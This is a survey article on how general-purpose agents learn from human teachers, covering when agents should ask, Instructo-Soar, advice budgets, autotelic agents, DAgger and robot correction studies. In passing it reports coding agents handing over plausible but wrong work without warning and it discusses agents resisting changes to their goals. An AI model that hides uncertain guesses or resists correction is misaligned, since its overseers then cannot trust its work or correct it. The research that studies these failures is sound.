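# Teacher-guided learning for general-purpose agents

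## What a teacher is to a general-purpose agent

In teacher-guided learning, an artificial agent gets part of the knowledge it needs from people while it is working. Its makers give it general abilities, such as reading documents, writing code or moving a robot arm, and its users teach it the rest by showing it a task, correcting it, scoring its attempts or answering its questions. The idea dates from 1950. It now matters in practice because organisations give long office and software tasks to agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

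### Guess, search or ask

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) gave AI agents a small purchasing task. Four suppliers offer the same goods and deliver in 4, 8, 12 and 16 days. The agent must order from the cheapest one that delivers in time, but the manager who delegated the job has not told it the deadline, which is 6, 10 or 14 days. Without the deadline, the agent can collect the quotes and work out each supplier's total cost, but it cannot choose a supplier.

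The agent could guess the limit. Suppose the three limits are equally common and price is unrelated to speed. The best guess is then 10 days, which means ordering from the cheaper of the two fastest suppliers. If the limit is 10 days, the order is right. If it is 6 days, the order is right half of the time, when the 4-day supplier is the cheaper of the two. If it is 14 days, the order is right two times in three and wrong only when the 12-day supplier is the cheapest of all three. Overall, the guess succeeds 13 times in 18, or about 72% of the time. One order in six arrives too late, and one in nine costs more than necessary. If slower delivery is always cheaper, the same guess succeeds only one time in three.

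Wang and colleagues leave guessing out of their model, though actual agents guess a great deal. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents with incomplete instructions tend to fill the gaps with confident assumptions and hand over plausible but wrong work without warning. They add that the usual tests of such agents encourage this habit, because a lucky guess earns the same score as a careful question.

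The agent could also search records of earlier purchases, which may contain the answer. This takes time and can fail, and an agent that relies on the wrong document is guessing without realizing it. In one bundle of documents from the experiment, the buyer's approved limit was 10 days, but the bundle also held an outdated revision with a limit of 5 days, an unapproved draft with 18 and a supplier's recommendation of 13.

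Or it could ask. One sentence from the manager settles the matter, at the price of an interruption and perhaps a wait.

An *agent* is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and affects what happens next. In this case, it observes quotes and records, and its actions are to read, calculate, ask and order. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, such as "search the records once, then ask" or "always assume ten days". People have policies too, including the manager, who would also have had to choose a supplier if doing the job in person. A *reward* is a number that scores how well the agent is doing, and the agent is trained to increase it. A simple reward for this task would be 1 for the right supplier and 0 for any other, with a small deduction for each question.

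The manager is the *teacher*, a person or a system standing in for one, who gives the agent information about what it should do. In the experiment, a script stood in for the manager and always returned the true limit. The teacher need not be better at the job than the agent. A manager who could not calculate a shipping charge would still know when the goods have to arrive. A *teaching signal* is anything from a teacher that can change the agent, such as the answer "ten days", a cancelled order, a mark out of ten, or a demonstration of how last month's purchase went. A *query* is a request by the agent for the teacher's help. *Availability* is how likely the teacher is to be able to respond at a given moment. Wang and colleagues divided the work into periods and tried one manager who was always available and another who was available in a quarter of the periods. A query to the second manager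 waits four periods on average, and that wait is one of the penalties in their formal model of when to ask.

### Why generality raises the question

The maker of a program that only buys paper for one firm can find out the firm's delivery limit and write it into the code. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) explains why this approach does not work for a general-purpose agent. Such an agent will meet many tasks in many circumstances, and both will change over its lifetime. Programming all the necessary knowledge in advance is nearly impossible, so the agent has to acquire knowledge while it is in use. At the time, engineers had to shut systems down and reprogram them for each new task. Huffman and Laird wanted an instructor to be able to teach the agent in ordinary language in the middle of a task, and they built a program, Instructo-Soar, to show that this could work.

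Language models have since made one half of this argument much weaker. Huffman and Laird worried mostly about procedures, such as how to push a button or turn on a light, and current models can already do a great many things without being taught. The agents in the purchasing experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and needed no teaching in how to do purchasing. They got all 640 quote extractions, 640 cost calculations and 640 final choices of supplier right. They also recognised every bundle of documents that contained the binding limit and rejected every bundle that did not, though Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they wrote the documents and do not expect it everywhere.

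The other half of the argument still holds. The agents lacked one number, which general training could not have supplied because it was one manager's decision about one order. Trinh and colleagues repeat a 2025 diagnosis that agents cannot get at knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Better models therefore need less teaching about how to do things, but they still need to be taught what somebody wants. If anything, they need more of this second kind of teaching, since people give more varied work to a more capable agent.

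### Turing's child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) contains an early statement of the idea. Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a human adult in conversation. He estimated from his own programming speed that sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might write the program if they threw nothing away. To find a faster method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would be far simpler, and then educating it.

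Turing's proposal has two parts, a child program and a process of education, which he expected to develop together. An experimenter teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, then tries another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also think of a change to fix it.

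Turing considered teaching such a machine by building it to repeat what led to a reward and avoid what led to a punishment. He taught a machine of his own a few things this way, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. He also saw that, however good the method, if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. A child who had to find the text of a poem by trying words, with a blow for every wrong one, would receive a great many blows. Similarly, with only a right-or-wrong score, the purchasing agent could place three wrong orders before it reached the right supplier. Even then it might not know the limit, since the same supplier can be the right choice under two different limits. It would learn more from the words "ten days" than from all of those scores together.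 Turing concluded that the machine also needs an "unemotional" channel, meaning a language in which the teacher can give it instructions.

Turing also observed that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what goes on inside it but can still predict its behaviour to some extent, and this remains true. A programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment of a computation, whereas a teacher works from the pupil's behaviour. The manager who has answered a question about delivery dates therefore has to watch later orders to tell how the agent understood the answer.

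### Learning alone and learning only from a teacher

Turing attributed the adult mind to its initial state, its education, and its other experience. Most later work on learning agents emphasizes one of the last two at the expense of the other.

At one extreme, an agent learns only from its own experience, usually through reinforcement learning, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes as learning by trial and error to maximise a reward set by the person training the system. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the strongest recent case for this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that the human data good enough to improve a strong agent is running out, and that human judgement limits any agent that learns from it. If an expert scores a proposed action before anyone has seen the result, they argue, the agent can never discover a strategy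 that the expert undervalues. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. Kahn reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence by reinforcement learning.

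AlphaProof's proof checker marks every attempt immediately and correctly, and a failed attempt harms nobody. The purchasing agent finds out how well it did only when the goods arrive, after the money is spent and the delivery is already late. Trial and error is also slow. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that the best-known successes of trial and error took weeks of heavily parallel computation, equivalent to centuries of human experience.

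A deeper problem is that an agent cannot learn what its user wants from experience alone. Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that decided everything by itself, with no regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. Silver and Sutton grant that pursuing a single reward does not, on the face of it, give people an agent they can steer towards whatever they want, and they sketch a remedy in which the user helps to define the reward. For a user who asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the combination over time. This proposal is reasonable, and it reintroduces a teacher. They make the same concession in a footnote, where they say that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that human interaction is part of its experience. Their disagreement with advocates of teaching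 is therefore mostly about how much should come from people, and whether people should judge actions in advance or report on their results.

The opposite extreme is an agent that does only what someone has taught it. Its behaviour is easier to direct because it has no other source of ideas. But Sigaud and colleagues object that it puts too heavy a load on the teacher, who has to monitor its progress and keep coming up with new tasks for as long as it learns. The agent also cannot discover anything its teacher does not already know how to show or ask for. When the teacher is away, it has no way to work out what to do in situations the lessons did not cover.

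Sigaud and colleagues want agents that set their own goals but can also take direction from people, which they call teachable autotelic agents. They draw on education research, which finds that children who explore with some help from an adult acquire skills better than children who are instructed step by step or left entirely alone. Machines differ from children in ways that matter here; for example, a machine can repeat an exercise a million times. But the practical case for combining exploration with teaching doesn't depend on the comparison with children, because people know things the agent cannot discover and don't have time to tell it everything.

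### Learning, asking and obeying

Suppose the manager does answer "ten days". The agent may or may not *learn* anything lasting from this. It might use the number for this order and then lose it, keep it as a rule for all of this manager's orders, or take it as a hint about how the manager weighs speed against price. Silver and Sutton observe that language-based systems have typically carried little or nothing over from one episode to the next, so an agent can ask an excellent question today and have to ask it again tomorrow. What the agent learns is separate from *when* it seeks teaching, since it might have asked at once, after a search, or not at all. Both are separate from whether it *obeys*. If the manager then told it to order from the cheapest supplier, who needs sixteen days, the agent would have to decide whether to follow that instruction.

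An agent that asks questions can seem to show good judgement when it is mostly doing as it was told. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, agents were far better at stopping to ask when told to than at noticing that they needed to know something. On tasks that called for an action, they asked a question in 78% of the cases where the user had requested a review first, usually just to get confirmation, and in 16% of the cases where the user had told them to act. Users left requirements unstated mostly on a different kind of task, requests for information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases.

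Learning what a person wants can make a robot less obedient. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines obedience as the probability that a robot follows an order, and compares two robots whose owner knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot does whatever she says. The other treats each order as evidence about her preferences and does whatever best serves its estimate of them. If its model of her is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average, and it does better unless her orders are always the best ones. It also follows fewer of her orders as it learns. But if its model leaves out something she cares about, she can be better off with the robot that simply obeys.

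An agent might also resist teaching. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) notes that many half-learned goals give an agent a reason to resist further changes to its goals, and constructs goals that lead an agent to accept changes when people request them through designated channels. Researchers call this property corrigibility, and it has its own literature. Work on teacher-guided learning assumes that the agent accepts teaching, and covers what it learns from a teacher and when it should seek one.

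## Choosing how the agent is built around its teacher

A designer must decide early who starts exchanges between the agent and its teacher. The agent can ask for help, the teacher can step in uninvited, or either can start. Huffman and Laird cite a study of human tutoring in which teachers started most exchanges at first, students started more as they learned, and students then asked less once they had mastered the task. Most artificial agents keep to one arrangement throughout. The designer must also choose how the teacher will teach, such as through words or demonstrations, and what the agent does when no teacher is present.

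### An agent that asks when it is stuck

In Huffman and Laird's Instructo-Soar, the agent initiates instruction. The program controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. At first it can go to a table, move its arm, and open or close its hand, but it does not know how to combine these movements to pick something up.

The agent asks for help when it reaches an *impasse*, where it does not know enough to choose an action or carry one out. Some earlier programs instead asked the teacher to check every step of their reasoning, which catches more errors but is more work for the teacher. An agent that asks only at impasses asks fewer questions as it learns, but some gaps in its knowledge never produce an impasse. For example, a robot that does a job correctly but in more steps than necessary never gets stuck, so it never asks about a shorter way.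 This problem was more serious in the coding agents that Trinh and colleagues tested. They could always write some code, so a missing requirement did not stop them.

Suppose the instructor tells Instructo-Soar to pick up the red block. The program has no action called "pick up", so it creates an empty one, reaches an impasse because the new action has no steps, and asks what to do. The instructor tells it to move to the yellow table and then to move its arm above the red block. The second instruction causes another impasse, because the robot's arm must be raised before it can move above something. The instructor adds "move up", and the program learns to raise the arm first in such cases. The instructor then tells it to move down, close the hand and move up again, and says that the action is finished.

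The program carries out each instruction as it arrives and memorises it by rote. It cannot explain the steps yet because it has no definition of what picking something up should achieve. At the end, it compares the room before and after, and guesses that every change is part of the goal. Here, the robot is now at a table and holding the block, and its hand and the block are in the air. The program shows this guess to the instructor, who can delete the condition of being at a table because it is only a side effect.

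Now that it has a goal, the program can explain the instructions. It recalls an instruction, simulates the step in the situation where it applied, and continues the simulation to see whether the later steps reach the goal. If they do, it keeps only the details on which success depended and stores them as a general rule. "Move to the yellow table" becomes, roughly, "to pick up a small object with an open hand, go to the table that the object is on". The rule drops the colour, which made no difference, and adds the size, because the robot's hand can only grasp small things. Once it has a rule for every step, the program can pick up a green block without further teaching, and it can react if another robot takes the block away halfway through.

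The simulation takes time, and if the program explains all the steps right after the first run, the robot stands still for about eleven seconds on the workstation that Huffman and Laird used. If it explains one step each time it repeats the task, the longest pause is about two seconds, but it needs N runs to generalise a task with N steps. An instructor can reduce the number of runs by teaching the task in parts. With H levels of evenly sized subtasks, it falls to H × N^(1/H), so nine steps taught as three subtasks of three steps each (H = 2) need 2 × 3 = 6 runs. In a test in which the robot moved one block to the left of another, a flat list of nine instructions took nine runs, and a less regular hierarchy of thirteen instructions took six.

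### When the agent cannot explain an instruction

Sometimes the simulation never reaches the goal because the program lacks some knowledge. The program then postpones the explanation, guesses what is missing, asks the teacher, or gives up on explaining, depending on the context of the instruction.

The program waits during the first run of a new task, because later steps should supply what is missing. It guesses when only a little is missing. For example, an instructor tells it to push the red button to turn on the light. The program can push buttons but has not learned what this one does, so in its simulation the light stays off. Since the instruction names one action and one purpose, the program guesses that the action achieves the purpose and asks the instructor to confirm. It also has to guess the conditions under which the action has that effect, and here it left out the button's colour,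 which the instructor had to add.

Asking is the default when neither of these fits. If an instructor tells the program never to grasp green blocks, it simulates grasping one, finds nothing wrong and asks why. The instructor may reply that green blocks are explosive. That completes the explanation, so the program will also avoid blue blocks if it later hears that they are explosive. If the instructor only says "Trust me", the program falls back on a cautious guess and learns to avoid holding green blocks, which wouldn't help it avoid explosive blue ones.

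The program stops trying to explain an instruction when any of several steps could contain the gap. To show this, Huffman and Laird removed its knowledge that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The program could no longer explain how its instructions led to picking anything up, so it used rough heuristics to guess a rule directly from each instruction. These rules were worse because they applied to every block, including blocks too large to grasp, and to no other objects.

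Huffman and Laird drew up eleven requirements for an agent that people can instruct flexibly, and Instructo-Soar meets seven of them at least in part. It cannot correct wrong knowledge or take an instruction it did not ask for. Such interruptions are hard to support because a new instruction can invalidate reasoning that is under way. But without them, a teacher who sees the agent about to make a mistake has to wait for its next question.

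### Asking fewer questions

Researchers now call this kind of work *interactive task learning*. A person teaches an agent a new task, including its goal, through natural interaction while the agent is working. Instructo-Soar asks at every impasse, even when a little search would find the answer, because its makers wanted to study instruction. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a later agent, also built in the Soar framework, that first tries sources that take less effort. Its task was to tidy a simulated office kitchen by putting away thirty objects and closing five doors or drawers. For each kind of object, the agent asked the language model GPT-3 where it should go, then asked the instructor whether that was right. It then searched for the steps by itself.

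With instruction alone, the agent learned the whole task from 757 words of teaching. Adding search cut this to 603 words, and adding both search and GPT-3 cut it to 360. With both, 43 of the 70 remaining instructions were a plain yes or no. When the agent accepted GPT-3's goals without checking them, the instructor needed only 76 words, but the agent achieved 54% of the goals. It tried to close a bin that had no lid, put empty bottles in the fridge, and put pantry items in the cupboard.

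GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the 54% is out of date as a measure of what an agent can do without a teacher. The pattern of errors is more likely to hold for newer models. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-3 suggest actions, its first suggestion was right 96% of the time, but it did much worse at suggesting goals. A better model would know more about kitchens, but it still could not know where a particular office keeps its food, or that a bottle is empty if the robot cannot perceive this. An agent like this one needs its teacher mostly to confirm goals, which takes much less of the teacher's time than dictating steps.

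### A teacher who steps in

An agent that decides when to ask for advice has to judge its own weaknesses, and a beginner is often bad at this. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let the teacher decide when to give advice and limited how often it could do so. The student was a program that learned by trial and error, and the teacher was a program that already knew the task and could tell the student which action to take next. The student took that action and learned from the result as it did from its own choices. In experiments with Pac-Man and with Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it.

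The simplest plan is to spend the whole budget at the beginning, when the student knows least. A better one is to save advice for moments when a wrong move would be costly. Let Q(s, a) be the teacher's estimate of the total future reward after action a in situation s. The importance of the situation is the gap between the best and the worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the teacher in Pac-Man estimates that the student will score another 3,000 points if it turns left and 2,950 if it turns right. The importance is the difference, 50, so with a threshold of 200 the teacher gives no advice. If turning right leads into a ghost and lowers that estimate to 400, the importance is 2,600 and the teacher gives advice. A teacher that can see the student's intended move uses even less advice, because it steps in only when that move is wrong.

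This limits how much advice the teacher gives, but the teacher still has to watch all the time to spot the important moments. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how much watching this takes. In its Pac-Man experiments, students learned best from a teacher that corrected wrong moves in important situations, averaging 3,056 points after 200 games with the teacher, against 2,688 with the next best method. But the teacher had to look at about 72,400 situations before its advice ran out. Among the methods where the student decided when to ask, the most demanding needed the teacher's attention in about 6,400 situations, but the student learned less.

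Amir and colleagues then split the decision between student and teacher. The student calls the teacher when its own estimates suggest that a situation is important, and the teacher decides whether to spend advice on it. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student is back on course. Because its estimates are poor, the student raises many false alarms, but the teacher can ignore these, and the student rarely misses an important situation. Students learned at least as well this way as under constant watching, and the teacher's attention was needed in about 64,700 situations. A student that called the teacher at random half of the time learned less and needed more of the teacher's attention.

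That is a saving of only about 11%, and the advice lasted for 140 games, against either 50 or 90 with constant watching (the paper gives both figures). Whether this is worthwhile depends on the teacher. Someone in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey and benefits from having to look up less often, whereas an expert who has come to a laboratory to train a robot would rather finish sooner. The joint scheme looks better with a more experienced student. When the student had already played 300 games alone instead of 100, the scheme saved the teacher about 92,000 situations and lasted only 10 games longer.

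Having the student call the teacher when it was uncertain worked badly in this game. When a student gives all its moves similar estimates, it may be unsure, or its choice of move may not matter much. Amir and colleagues expect this approach to work better in tasks where the agent can undo almost anything, such as mapping unknown territory.

Their experiments also show why an agent can need a teacher even after a lot of practice. In Pac-Man, eating a power pellet lets the player eat ghosts for a short time. A student that first trained in a version without these pellets never learned to use them in the full game, because it had already settled on giving them little weight. More practice alone did not help, but the student improved quickly with advice.

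In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) had teachers learn when to give advice instead of following a fixed rule. They also found that the spread of a teacher's scores relative to their average matters when choosing whose advice to use, so the teacher need not be the best player available.

### How the teaching arrives

In all of these advice experiments, the teacher could only name an action, but people can teach in more ways. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish a social channel, which carries instructions, feedback and glances, from a task channel, which carries the partners' actions. The learner can use both channels too. It uses the social channel when it asks a question, and the task channel when it attempts the task, which shows the teacher what it can do.

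An invented lesson in *Task Instruction* by Shah, Gluck and colleagues (2019) shows why one channel of instruction is often not enough. A teacher shows a robot how to clean a window with a cloth, then hands it a sponge because its gripper cannot hold the cloth. The robot places the sponge gently on the glass, takes it off and puts it on the windowsill where the teacher had left the cloth. It has copied where the cloth ended up and missed that the wiping mattered. A slower demonstration corrects this, but the robot then stops after a few strokes, and the teacher has to tell it to continue until no cleaning product is left on the glass. Later, the robot may find a spot of paint that the sponge does not remove and tell the teacher that they need another tool. Shah and colleagues take this as a reason not to fix in advance who teaches and who learns.

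*Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) proposes nine methods of tutoring artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can handle a very wide range of tasks. A tutor can change the task by splitting it into parts (decomposition), starting with an easy version (simplification), or choosing the situations that give the learner the most trouble (situation selection). Heuristic rewarding gives extra points for promising moves, such as capturing a piece in chess. If those points are too generous, the learner may keep capturing pieces when it could have won. In teleoperation, the tutor takes over the learner's controls, as a tennis coach moves a pupil's arm.

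In demonstration, the learner has to work out how the tutor's movements correspond to its own. In coaching, the tutor tells it what to do at each moment. Explanation, in which the tutor tells it in advance how to approach the task, demands the most because the learner needs language, a good memory and earlier knowledge to connect the new knowledge to. In cooperation, tutor and learner do the job together at first.

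Bieger and colleagues tried seven of these methods on a simple learning program that had to cross a grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do both. They plot cases in which each method sped up learning, but describe these as illustrations rather than an experimental study. They selected positive results, and the tasks were so simple that their versions of coaching and demonstration were almost the same. Their list is useful for finding options, but it does not show which work best.

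The right method also depends on the learner. Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink (2017), in *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, point out that explaining something by analogy is pointless if the system cannot reason by analogy. Their framework is also conceptual, with no experiments, and treats learners, tasks, testing, training and teaching as five interdependent subjects. They treat testing as a separate subject because a teacher has to know what the pupil knows, and a bad result can mean that the pupil lacks the skill, misunderstood the instruction, or is pursuing another goal.

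### What the agent does while nobody is there

When its teacher is absent, Instructo-Soar can perform the tasks it has learned, but at the next impasse it can only ask and wait. A student that learns by trial and error can carry on, and it can also reuse old advice. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020), the student chooses between exploring, asking and repeating an action that the teacher advised before. Repeating an action can help because, in an unpredictable environment, doing the right thing once may not be enough to learn it. Students that reused advice clearly outperformed those that did not.

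The teachable autotelic agents of Sigaud and colleagues set their own goals and judge for themselves whether they have reached them, so they always have something to work on. One example, IMAGINE, explores a simulated playground while a simulated tutor describes interesting things it does, such as grasping a red rose. From these descriptions, the agent learns to recognise when a sentence is true of its situation. It can then use the sentence as a goal and reward itself for reaching it, even with no tutor present. It also recombines words from different sentences to invent goals the tutor never mentioned.

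*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) measured how little tutoring such an agent needs. The agent, GANGSTR, controls a simulated robot arm and five blocks. Its goals are arrangements of the blocks, described by which blocks are close together and which are on top of others. About 70,000 arrangements are physically possible. Left alone, the agent picks goals from the arrangements it has already come across. It never comes across a stack of four or five blocks, so it never tries to build one.

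In the Help Me Explore protocol, a programmed partner joins the agent for some training episodes. The partner has a map of all the arrangements and a list of those the agent has discovered. It first proposes a *frontier goal*, which is an arrangement the agent has already discovered that is one move away from an undiscovered one, such as a stack of three. If the agent succeeds, the partner proposes the undiscovered arrangement, the *beyond goal*, such as a stack of four. The partner never shows the agent how to build anything. If the agent fails at the beyond goal, it stores the pair of goals. In about half of the episodes it does alone, it practises stored pairs as if the partner were there.

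All the agents with a partner outperformed the agent without one by more than 30%. A partner in one episode out of a thousand made a significant difference, and one in five hundred was enough for the agent to master every type of arrangement in the test. More tutoring sped up learning to a point, but agents with a partner in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than agents with a partner in all of them. At 20%, the partner had nothing left to propose after about 30% of the training. Agents that used either of two automatic methods to choose goals, without a partner, did worse than the agent tutored in one episode out of five hundred.

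Practising alone mattered most when the partner was rarely present. When a partner was present in 20% of episodes, agents that could not practise stored goals still succeeded, though more slowly. When a partner was present in only 0.2% of episodes, they struggled. If the teacher is expected to be away most of the time, designers should therefore work as much on how the agent uses what it has already been taught as on how it asks for new lessons.

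These figures are probably too optimistic for human teachers. The partner knew every possible arrangement and everything the agent had discovered, and it stated goals in the agent's own internal notation. A person has none of these advantages. One episode in five hundred can also still mean many lessons if training is long. Sigaud and colleagues add that the agent drops whatever it is doing to pursue any goal the partner suggests. They want future agents to weigh such suggestions against their own goals, which would make some agents more teachable than others.

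Practice also can't teach the agent facts that only a person knows, such as the purchasing manager's deadline. With that exception, the designs compare as follows. The numbers come from the experiments, and the other entries follow from how each design works.

| Design | Teacher always available | Teacher sometimes available | Teacher never available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher checks every step | Catches the most errors, but takes the most time | Work waits for each check | Cannot work as intended |
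| Agent asks at an impasse (Instructo-Soar) | Works well; questions become rarer as it learns | Does familiar tasks and waits at each new impasse | Limited to what it already knows |
| Agent tries search and a language model first | Learned the whole kitchen task with less than half the words | Can work out steps alone; goals wait for confirmation | 54% of goals with GPT-3 |
| Teacher steps in, on an advice budget | Among the best learning in Pac-Man, with constant watching | Teacher misses important moments while away | Ordinary trial and error |
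| Agent calls, teacher decides | Similar learning with about 11% less watching | Teacher can rest between calls, but must stay reachable for longer | Ordinary trial and error |
| Teachable autotelic agent (Help Me Explore) | Learns everything, but more slowly than with a partner in 5–20% of episodes | Best fit; one episode in five hundred was enough | Keeps exploring, but never builds the tallest stacks |

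## Training on demonstrations and corrections

A lesson has lasting use only if it changes the agent's policy, no matter who starts it. Instructo-Soar did this by turning each instruction into a rule. Most current agents are neural networks, which instead learn from large numbers of examples. The simplest way to get examples is to record the teacher doing the task.

Suppose a person plays a racing game while a computer stores what the screen shows at each moment and how the person steers. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy until it predicts the steering from the screen as accurately as possible. This is *behaviour cloning*. It needs no reward and no trial and error. In symbols, it chooses the policy π with the lowest average error ℓ:

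π̂ = arg min E[ℓ(s, π)], where s ranges over the situations the teacher visited

Once the agent is driving, it will sometimes face situations that the recording doesn't cover. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recording contains few examples of how to get back from the edge. If the agent steers slightly wrong and drifts there, it has learned little about how to recover, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from its training data.

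### How small errors compound

There is a limit to the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as a bound. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the total cost over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the agent's action differs from the teacher's in a situation the teacher would have visited. Then:

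J(agent) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The square appears because the agent can make its first error at any of T steps, and that error can spoil up to T steps.

If a task takes 100 steps and the agent errs in 1% of the situations in the teacher's recordings, the bound on its extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is the most extra cost that 100 steps can produce, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the error rate might suggest only one mistake per run. For the bound to fall to 1, the agent would have to err only once in ten thousand situations.

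That is the worst case, but milder assumptions also give bad results. If the agent errs 1% of the time while on the teacher's path and gets every step wrong after its first error, the probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Summed over 100 steps, this gives about 37 wrong steps per run. Doubling the length to 200 steps roughly triples the errors, to about 114. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a second error can put the learner back on track, but their formula still gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. A cloned policy can therefore do very well in tests on recordings and still fail when it has to act.

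### Labelling the agent's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples in the situations where the agent actually ends up:

1. The teacher does the task, and the agent trains on the recording.
2. The agent does the task itself and reaches some situations the teacher never visited.
3. For each situation the agent reached, the teacher says what the right action would have been.
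4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the agent trains again on the whole collection.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the designer keeps the policy that performs best in a separate test.

In the early rounds, the teacher can make some of the decisions in step 2, because a poor early policy may otherwise spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach. But Ross and colleagues found that giving the agent full control after the first round often works best.

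With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy for which:

J(agent) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Here, ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations from all the rounds. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher needs at most three steps' worth of cost to repair any mistake, u is 3, and the bound for the same 100-step task is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3, plus the constant.

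The error therefore grows in proportion to T only if u stays small, so the teacher must be able to recover from the agent's mistakes within a few steps, as a driver does by steering back from the edge of the road. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, as a crash would, u is as large as T and the bound is no better than before. The agent must also be able to learn the right actions in all of these situations, which may be harder than copying the teacher's recorded runs, so an error rate of 0.01 on the recordings does not guarantee the same rate on the larger collection.

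DAgger also takes much more of the teacher's time, because the teacher has to label every step of every run, including the steps the agent got right. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT, and each run is T steps long. With u and the number of runs per round fixed, doubling the length of the task would therefore roughly quadruple the number of labels. This ignores sampling error; with only a few runs per round, the number of rounds that Ross and colleagues can prove sufficient grows with T², although they expect a finer analysis could reduce this. In practice, projects stop much sooner, and the robot experiments below used two or three rounds.

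### Taking over from a robot

Labelling how a robot arm should have moved at each of several thousand moments is awkward. A variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) avoids this labelling but still needs a person to watch the robot. The person takes the controls when the robot is doing badly and hands them back afterwards, and the robot then trains on what the person did.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines the same kind of takeover with trial and error. Its system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a program that recognises success from camera images, trained on data that takes about five minutes to collect. The robot then practises and is rewarded only for completing the task. A person with a 3D mouse takes over when the robot gets stuck or is heading for a situation it cannot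 get out of. Half of the learning algorithm's training examples come from a store of demonstrations and takeovers, and half from the robot's recent experience, which also includes the takeovers. The robot learns which actions lead to success, so it does not have to copy the person if it finds something better.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of twelve tasks. For ten of them, they compared it with an HG-DAgger policy that had the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers. For Jenga whipping (knocking one block out of a tower with a whip) and flipping an object in a pan, takeovers were impractical, so the comparison policy learned from demonstrations alone. These are some of the results, usually over 100 trials:

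| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

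Across all twelve tasks, imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, compared with 100% for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. Imitation cannot improve on a slow or clumsy teacher, whereas HIL-SERL is rewarded for finishing sooner.

When Luo and colleagues removed the human takeovers and supplied 200 demonstrations instead, success fell to 0% on the dashboard task and 48% on the memory card task, but stayed at 100% on object flipping. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot failed at all three. Short, specific corrections worked better than long ones that finished the task, because the long ones led the robot to overestimate its chances of success from the situations where the person had stepped in.

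### Training general robot models on corrections

HIL-SERL produces specialist policies. Many laboratories now start instead from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They then use corrections to make it reliable at particular tasks.

Ross and colleagues' theory predicts that examples from the agent's own mistakes should help more than extra demonstrations. *DreamVLA* (2026) tests this on four tasks with a simulated humanoid robot and another program as the teacher. With 200 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 0%, 51%, 59% and 0% of runs. With 800, the rates were almost the same (0%, 54%, 57% and 0%). When the additional 600 examples came from three rounds of DAgger instead, the rates were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so chance could explain some of the gain on the second and third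 tasks, but not the gain on the first and fourth.

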